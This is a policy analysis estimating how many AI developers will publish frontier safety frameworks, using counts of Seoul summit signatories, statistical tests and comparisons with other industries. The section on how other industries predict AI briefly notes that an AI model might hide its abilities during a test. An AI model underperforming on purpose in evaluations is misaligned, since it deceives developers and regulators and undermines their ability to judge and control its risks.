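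Looser rules might not help small companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* warns that they could strengthen the large foreign technology companies that already dominate the market. It also calls the official estimates of savings simplistic.

Exemptions work less well when the pressure on small developers comes from private companies rather than the law. Legislators can write a revenue threshold into a law, but a bank or insurer may send the same questionnaire to a company with five employees as to Google. A shared short form, based on the first stage of METR's template, would reduce the burden on small developers if large customers agreed to accept it.

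Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because a customer or insurer that insists on filters will exclude them. Requiring tests before release would treat open and closed models more equally, and everyone who builds on an open-weight model could use the results. If 100 companies adapted the same model and split the cost of a €100,000 outside test, each would pay €1,000. But adapting a model can remove its safeguards or give it new abilities, so some of those companies would still need their own tests.

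## What predicts uptake outside the leading labs, and what rate should one expect?

Size is the best available predictor of whether a developer outside the leading labs will publish a safety framework. One should expect about 36% of those that promise a framework to publish it. For those that don't promise one, 10–20% is more realistic.

These estimates use METR's count of the 20 Seoul signatories in December 2025, the last before California's SB 53 took effect.

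### Frontier Model Forum members and everyone else

Six of the 20 signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six had published a framework by December 2025, compared with six of the other 14 (43%).

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If the 12 frameworks were dealt out at random among the 20 companies, the first Forum member would have a 12 in 20 chance of getting one, the second would then have an 11 in 19 chance, and so on down to 7 in 15 for the sixth. Multiplying these six fractions gives a 2.4% probability that all six members get one. This is the one-sided test, which counts only results that favour members. Including results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely raises the probability to about 4%.

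Much of that result comes from the leading labs, which are half of the Forum's members. Without them, uptake is three out of three among members and six out of 14 among non-members. A difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the evidence that membership matters outside the leading labs is weak.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum may also reflect a company's size or its prior intent to adopt safeguards. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it has the resources to develop or deploy advanced models at scale. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have safety reviews that can delay a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Most start-ups would fail the first condition, and a company with no interest in safety would have little reason to meet the others.

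Amazon, Meta and Microsoft joined the Forum before they published their frameworks, so membership itself could have had some effect. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, but these three might well have published their frameworks without that help.

Members' frameworks also tend to be more thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The six members averaged 24% and the six other publishers 14%. In METR's comparison, all six members explain how they will avoid underestimating a model's abilities in tests, but only one of the other publishers, G42, does.

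G42 also scored 24%, ahead of four Forum members. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did the scoring, had helped write G42's framework, so this score deserves some caution. The score may also mean that outside help can make up for a developer's inexperience.

### Comparing the 14 other signatories

The table below uses METR's list of who had published. The last three columns are rough classifications based on general knowledge of the companies in late 2025, and G42 and Magic are the hardest to classify. The revenue cutoff is $500 million a year, the SB 53 threshold according to Steptoe.

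| Company | Framework | Home | Revenue above $500 million | Has released open-weight models | Sells AI mainly to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Yes | Canada | No | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | United Arab Emirates | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | United States | No | No | Few customers |
| Naver | Yes | South Korea | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
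| xAI | Yes | United States | Yes, with X | Yes | No |
| 01.AI | No | China | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | No | United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection AI | No | United States | No | No | Yes |
| Minimax | No | China | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Samsung | No | South Korea | Yes | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No |
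| Zhipu AI | No | China | No | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six large companies had published a framework (67%), compared with two of the eight smaller ones (25%). If size made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 16% of the time, so these companies alone are weak evidence that larger companies are more likely to publish one.

The gap between large and small companies widens if the documents from IBM and Samsung count. All six large companies would then have published something, compared with the same two small ones, and the chance of that split would fall to about 1%. But the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) called for a framework "focused on severe risks", and METR did not count either document as such a framework.

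Evidence from other fields strengthens the case that larger companies are more likely to adopt precautions. In the 33/50 programme, 64% of the largest polluters joined, compared with 18% of the other companies invited in 1991. Image generators that ran on a company's own model were about three times as likely to mark their images as those that didn't. Cost may explain the effect of size, because tests and paperwork take up a much larger share of a small company's revenue.

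None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, while six of the other 11 had. All three were also small, so their size could explain this equally well. Chinese rules may also contribute. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that public-facing generative models in China must pass a government security assessment before release. The rules mainly target content and security rather than catastrophic risks, but a company that already has to satisfy a regulator may see less need for its own framework.

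Releasing open weights made little difference to whether a company had a safety framework. Five of the 11 companies that had released them had a framework, as did one of the three that had not. Selling mainly to businesses also made little difference. Three of the eight companies that did so had a framework, as did three of the other six. Business customers seem to encourage security certificates more than safety frameworks.

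Other signs of good intentions also did not reliably predict whether a company would publish a framework. IBM and Mistral signed the European Code of Practice without having published one. Zhipu's chief executive signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had done, according to the Future of Life Institute. Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026.

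### Ranking the predictors

This ranking gives more weight to the earlier evidence than to the 14 companies:

| Rank | Predictor of uptake | Among the 14 signatories | Evidence from other precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large size | 4 of 6 large, 2 of 8 small | Strong and consistent across several fields |
| 2 | Expected regulation | Hard to separate from size | Strong for reactor vents and car brakes, though not always sufficient |
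| 3 | A direct request and a public deadline | No comparison possible, because all 14 had both | 17% of companies invited to 33/50 joined, against 0.3% of the rest |
| 4 | A home outside China | 6 of 11, against 0 of 3 in China | Little that is comparable |
| 5 | Business customers | 3 of 8, against 3 of 6 | Helps when customers ask for the precaution |
| 6 | Closed weights | 1 of 3, against 5 of 11 | Little that is comparable |

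Forum membership is left out because it overlaps so much with size. Every member is a large American company, so the data cannot separate the effects of membership, money and being based in the US. They also cannot separate the effect of being based in China from that of being small, because no large Chinese company signed in Seoul.

Size and expected regulation are also correlated. SB 53's full duties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold, so large companies had more reason to expect a legal requirement. A statistical model could in principle separate the predictors, but it would need far more than 14 companies. Only six of the 14 are publishers, so one company's decision can reverse a finding.

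### An estimate for ten more developers

Suppose ten more developers outside the Forum promise to publish a framework. The closest reference class is the 14 existing signatories, 43% of whom kept that promise. But if two of them had decided differently, the rate could have been 29% or 57%. A forecaster should therefore combine this rate with evidence from other voluntary precautions.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to express a starting belief about the adoption rate, called a prior. It describes how plausible each possible rate is, using two numbers that act like counts of adopters and non-adopters. For example, Beta(2,6) represents what a forecaster might believe after watching two companies adopt a precaution and six decline. Its average is 2 out of 8, or 25%.

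The forecaster updates the prior by adding the new counts. Six of the 14 signatories published and eight did not, which gives 2 + 6 = 8 adopters and 6 + 8 = 14 non-adopters. The updated distribution is Beta(8,14), with a mean of 8/22, or 36%.

The 25% prior is a judgement that lies between the 13% of eligible companies that joined 33/50 and the 49% of address holders that published route records. Someone who thinks AI frameworks resemble the least popular internet standards might choose Beta(1,9) (mean 10%). An optimist could note that the signatories had already made a promise, and that 76% of the 33/50 members with measurable pledges kept them, which would justify something like Beta(6,2) (mean 75%).

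| What the estimate assumes | Prior | New evidence | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | Beta(2,6) | 6 of 14 | 36% |
| Pessimistic prior | Beta(1,9) | 6 of 14 | 29% |
| Optimistic prior | Beta(6,2) | 6 of 14 | 55% |
| xAI and Nvidia left out | Beta(2,6) | 4 of 12 | 30% |
| Small signatories only | Beta(2,6) | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| IBM and Samsung documents counted | Beta(2,6) | 8 of 14 | 45% |

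The prior strongly affects the estimate because it has as much weight as eight or ten real companies, and there are only 14 in the data. Leaving out xAI and Nvidia is reasonable because they have far more money than most developers that have yet to decide. If all ten new signatories were small, 25% would be the better estimate.

Under the main estimate, about 3.6 of the ten developers would publish on average. There is roughly a 91% chance that between one and six would, and a 31% chance that at least five would.

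The chance that all ten would publish is about 0.04%. The first developer has an 8 in 22 chance of publishing. If it does, the count gains one adopter, so the second has a 9 in 23 chance, and so on up to 17 in 31 for the tenth. The overall chance is the product of these ten fractions. A forecaster who was certain that the rate was 36% would get only 0.004%. Uncertainty makes unanimous adoption more likely, because the true rate might be much higher than 36%.

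Even 0.04% may be too low, since the method assumes that developers don't influence each other. In Granovetter's threshold model, one company's decision can set off many others. A new law or a large customer's demand could also push all ten toward the same decision. The calculation suggests that universal adoption is very unlikely unless something links the developers' decisions.

### Developers that never signed

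The estimate should be lower for developers that have made no promise. Many of the companies that chose to sign in Seoul probably expected to publish a framework, and they also had a public deadline to meet. All 12 company frameworks METR found in December 2025 came from signatories.

Data on Chinese developers allow a rough estimate. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study of nine leading companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Seven of the nine had not signed the Seoul commitments: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and Tencent. None of the seven was among METR's 12 publishers. Updating a Beta(2,6) prior with no adopters out of seven gives an expected adoption rate of 2/15, or about 13%.

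That figure may not apply elsewhere, because all seven companies are Chinese. Several are also large or well known, so obscure start-ups in other countries could have an even lower rate.

DeepSeek has since published a framework. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the December 2026 policy sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with existing ones. DeepSeek can release the weights of a model in the lowest tier under its normal procedures. Before releasing the weights of a model in the highest tier, it must document that the model is safely below the company's danger limits.

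Counting DeepSeek as one adopter out of seven raises the estimate from 13% to 20%. But DeepSeek's policy may not be entirely voluntary. Its title refers to "systemic risk", a term from the European Union's AI Act, and the Act's duties for models with systemic risk became enforceable in August 2026.

### From publishing to implementing

The 36% estimate covers only publication, and a company can publish a framework that commits it to little. Of the 14 companies, only G42 published a framework containing all nine of METR's elements. Updating the same prior with one adopter out of 14 gives an estimated adoption rate of 14% for a framework that complete.

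Developers don't always keep the commitments they publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had included specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking ability. The final version, published a month after the model's release, left them out.

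Companies with frameworks may also still be putting them into practice. The Future of Life Institute's index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's status comes from its own survey answers, so it is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

Publishing a framework is not a reliable guide to a company's other safety work either. IBM did not publish one, but it scored 53% on Wang and colleagues' scale for the White House commitments, higher than Nvidia (50%) and Cohere (43%), which both published frameworks.

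As a rough estimate, new signatories will demonstrably carry out about 15% of what they promise as a group. This assumes that 36% of them publish a framework and carry out 41% of it, which is about the share of the White House items that companies outside the Forum could show they had met. The true figure could be higher because companies do some safety work without disclosing it, or lower because many of the White House items were easier than the most demanding promises in a framework.

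The share also depends on whether one counts companies or models. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which three of 13 Chinese developers (23%) had published results of risk evaluations. SemiAnalysis counted individual releases and found published safety results for only 31 of 857 (3.6%), nine of them available by launch. A developer that publishes results for one model and then releases 20 others without any would count as an adopter in the survey but barely change SemiAnalysis's rate. The two studies also cover different companies and periods, and neither includes unpublished tests.

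### How far can other industries predict AI?

AI differs from the industries behind the prior in at least five ways, but these differences have a limited effect on the final estimate. Six of the 14 signatories published under the conditions AI companies face, so only the prior needs adjusting. Lowering its average from 25% to 15%, with the same weight, would reduce the final estimate from 36% to 33%, and raising it to 35% would increase the estimate to 40%.

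The speed of AI development probably lowers the rate of uptake one should expect. Many of the internet standards had 10 or 20 years to spread, while an AI model can become outdated within months. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved their safety practices gradually by learning from accidents. US nuclear operators set up their peer inspections after Three Mile Island. AI developers may not get a similar warning before a much worse accident. But the number of published frameworks rose from 3 to 12 in 19 months, so companies can write one quickly when they want to.

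Concentration has the opposite effect, at least at the top of the industry. A few companies train the most capable models, and governments can pressure each one by name, as the US regulator did with 20 carmakers. This is a good reason to expect high coverage among those companies, but a much weaker reason to expect it among the hundreds of smaller developers, which receive little individual attention.

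Rivalry lowers uptake, especially of expensive precautions. AI developers compete much more directly than the nuclear utilities did, and a developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks. Publishing a framework costs much less than a delay, so rivalry should reduce the 36% only slightly but have a larger effect on whether companies keep their promises.

Secrecy also matters more after a developer publishes its framework. Anyone can check whether the framework exists, but, as with DNA screening, few outsiders can check whether the developer follows it. An AI model might also hide its abilities during a test, so even an honest developer could wrongly believe it had met its own standard.

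The harm that one non-adopter could do probably raises uptake a little, because it gives rivals a reason to press a careless company to improve, as the nuclear utilities did. But it also makes partial uptake less reassuring, since any developer that hasn't adopted the precaution could still cause a disaster.

These differences might lower the estimate for publishing by a few percentage points, much less than its margin of error. They are a stronger reason for pessimism about implementation.

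### The best case for higher uptake

The strongest evidence for higher uptake is how much Chinese developers changed in late 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an 81-page safety document that Tencent published with its Hy4 model, including outside tests for severe risks. Moonshot reduced one model's hacking abilities, and Zhipu reviewed the security of one of its own models before releasing the weights in stages. Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed.

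These steps can lose a company users or sales, and companies that had not signed in Seoul took most of them. A forecast based only on the December 2025 count would have missed the change. Low uptake in one year can also precede a rapid rise, as it did for HTTPS.

Copying other companies could also make frameworks easier to write. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. A newcomer could therefore write a much better framework than most current ones without inventing anything. DeepSeek's policy already draws on danger limits published by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

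DeepSeek's policy also weakens the argument that open-weight developers cannot make serious commitments. The company promises that before it releases any model's weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. An ethics committee must also approve the release if the model is in the upper two tiers.

Another argument for expecting a rate above the prior is that many of the businesses counted in the prior had never heard of the precaution. Only about 12% of UK businesses knew of the Cyber Essentials certificate, for example. Most companies that train large AI models know about safety frameworks, so lack of awareness should hold back fewer of them.

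### The best case for lower uptake

The next ten developers may be less willing to adopt safeguards than the first 14, just as later groups did worse on the White House commitments and joined the 33/50 programme less often.

The signatories Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Zhipu's later security reviews show that a company can take some precautions without a framework, but they don't fulfil its Seoul promise.

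Small developers also face less regulatory pressure. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempts smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. An exempt start-up may conclude that nobody expects it to have a framework. CSIS found that stricter state bills have failed, which also limits the threat of a tougher law. Small developers could also leave the effort to others, like the firms that contribute nothing in Dawson and Segerson's model.

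Existing frameworks may also become weaker examples to follow. Four large developers have already retreated from promises to pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure their risks against competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. DeepSeek's tiers depend partly on such comparisons. If another company releases a more powerful open-weight model, a DeepSeek model that once needed extra approval could fall into the lowest tier without becoming any safer. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety analyses.

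Higher estimates of uptake are more convincing for large or prominent developers, since nearly all of the recent examples come from them. Small developers have less money, get less public attention and face weaker legal pressure, so lower estimates fit them better. An estimate above 36% would be reasonable for a company like Tencent if it promised to publish a framework, while 25% or less fits a typical start-up better.
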